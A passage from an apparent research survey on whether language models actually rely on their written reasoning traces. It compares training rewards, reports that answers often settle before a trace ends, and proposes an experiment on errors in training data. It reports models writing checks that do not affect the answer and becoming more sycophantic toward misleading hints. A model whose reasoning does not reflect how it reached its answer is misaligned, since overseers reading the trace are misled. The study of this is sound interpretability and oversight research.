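They trained Gemma-3-4B on two puzzles with several different rewards. Some rewards paid more if cutting the trace short made the answer less likely, and another paid more if planting errors did. Their own reward scrambles the order of the lines:

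$$F=\ell(s)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\tilde s_j)$$

Here s is the original trace, each s̃ is a scrambled copy, M is the number of copies, and ℓ is the average log-probability of the model's answer given a trace. The score is high if the answer becomes much less likely when the trace's lines are scrambled. In every case, only correct answers received the extra reward.

| Extra reward | Average trace length | Traces that derive the answer | Steps that try a calculation | Accuracy on new puzzles | Hints acknowledged |
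|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,890 tokens | – | 80% | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| Cutting the trace (early answering) | 350 tokens | 27% | – | 34.2% | 4.8% |
| Cutting the trace (CIR) | 316 tokens | 30% | – | 34.2% | 10.7% |
| Planting errors | – | – | 31% | 43.0% | 16.1% |
| Scrambling lines | 1,762 tokens | 74% | 74% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

When the reward depended on cutting the trace, the model wrote short traces with little useful content. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that its answers then became closer to guesses, which change easily wherever the trace is cut. When the reward depended on planted errors, the model explored less and corrected itself less often. A model that never checks its steps will follow a planted error more reliably, so it scores well on reliance even though it no longer catches its own mistakes.

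The scrambling reward avoided these problems, but a frozen copy of the original model calculates the score. The reward therefore measures whether the original model would need the lines in order, not whether the newly trained model uses them. Scrambling also can't detect reliance on steps that work in any order, such as a list of three people's heights.

Yu, Chen and colleagues argue that their scrambling score is less sensitive than the others to changes in content. When they gave away the answer in a sentence inserted at different points in a trace, the scrambling score varied only between 0.07 and 0.12, while the planted-error score varied between 0.36 and 0.54. But the two scores are on different scales, and the scrambling score varied more in relative terms. Its highest value was about 70% above its lowest, compared with 50% for the planted-error score.

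Greater reliance on the trace also had drawbacks. The model trained with the scrambling reward was the most likely to give in to a misleading hint, with a sycophancy score of 0.218 compared with 0.139 for ordinary reinforcement learning. It also declined unanswerable questions less often. Yu, Chen and colleagues think a model that depends more on its trace is more easily influenced by whatever the trace contains.

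### Answers that settle before the trace ends

A model can follow part of a trace and bypass the rest. To find where this change happens, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces off after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. After that, the models often kept writing checks and expressions of doubt, but cutting this text made little difference to the answer.

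They used only traces that had clearly improved on the model's direct answer, so the model needed at least part of each one. On competition problems, they then changed a share of the numbers on one side of the boundary. These are the shares of answers from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, that stayed the same:

| Numbers changed | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
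| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Early errors did far more damage, but 28% of answers still changed when half of the numbers in the later text were wrong. The comparison also favours the later text, because the model could still use the correct early steps when the later text was changed. When the researchers changed the early steps, they removed everything after the boundary.

Suppose a model is counting the divisors of 360. It factors the number, multiplies 4 × 3 × 2 to get 24, and then writes two paragraphs checking the result. Altering the multiplication will probably change the answer, but altering the check may have no effect. A single reliance score for the whole trace would not show this difference. The score Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues used would also be lower for this trace than for one without the check, even if the answer depended equally on the multiplication in both.

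How early a model settled on an answer depended more on the model than on the task. Google's gemma-4-26B usually settled after 13% to 23% of its trace, while gpt-oss-20b took 43% to 68%. Jia and Mu also found that late steps matter less. Gemma-2-9B followed 33.5% of errors planted a quarter of the way through a solution and 22.5% of those planted three-quarters of the way through, partly because fewer steps remained for the error to affect.

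The position of errors in training traces may therefore matter as much as their number. The step error rate counts an error in a check that doesn't affect the answer the same as an error in the calculation that produced the answer. If a teacher makes most of its mistakes while checking, its student might learn to bypass the checks but still follow the main calculation. None of these studies varied the position of errors in the training data.

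### An experiment that would test the threshold

Several studies come close to testing for a critical error rate in pretrained models. *Shape of Thought* controlled the errors in the training traces but mainly measured answer accuracy. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measured how much models relied on their written steps, but didn't vary the errors. Zhang, Du and colleagues varied the errors and measured reliance, but they used small transformers and compared only clean and noisy training.

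A direct test could use generated word problems like those in iGSM. It would need the following parts:

1. **Two levels of difficulty.** Before training, the researchers would measure how often each pretrained model solves the problems without a trace. One set should be easy to answer directly and the other nearly impossible.
2. **Controlled errors.** They would fine-tune copies of the model with step error rates of, say, 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 70%, each with prompt error rates of 1% and 10%. All sets should have the same problems and similar trace lengths. Extra sets with propagating errors would show whether those encourage following.
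3. **Repeated runs and checkpoints.** Wang and colleagues' results varied between runs, so each setting needs at least three. Six step error rates, two prompt error rates, two levels of difficulty and three runs make 72 fine-tuned models for each size of model. Testing each one several times during training would show whether the threshold moves, and limiting training to one pass over the data would make memorising the answers harder.
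4. **Altered steps with known consequences.** A program would alter one written value in each trace, as in the salt marsh example. The researchers would test each model twice, once with an immediate answer and once with room to keep writing, to separate bypassing from written correction.

The choice of measure matters. The score that *LIFT* uses tracks only the original answer, so it would also rise if the model became confused, as Wang and colleagues' models did in their mixed phase. It would be better to compare the two answers that matter:

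$$R=\ln p(\text{answer from the altered step})-\ln p(\text{answer from the question})$$

If the question is 3 × 4 + 5 − 2 and the altered step reads 20 − 2, following the step gives 18, while the correct answer is 15. R is positive when the model favours 18 and is following the step, and negative when it favours 15 and is bypassing it. If both answers are unlikely, the model is doing neither, so the researchers should report the two probabilities as well as R.

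They would also have to cut each trace before any line that states the final answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 32 billion parameters tend to repeat an explicit answer line even when the reasoning before it leads to a different answer. A model might copy this line, which would make it appear to bypass the altered step if the line still read 15, or to follow the step if the researchers had changed the line to 18.

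With 1,000 altered problems for each model, the share of answers that follow the step would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the threshold view holds for pretrained models, that share should fall steeply as the step error rate rises, and the fall should start at a higher step error rate when more questions are corrupted or the problems are harder to answer directly. If the share stayed high at every step error rate on the easy problems, where bypassing the steps would help, the threshold in small transformers would probably not apply to larger models fine-tuned in the usual way.
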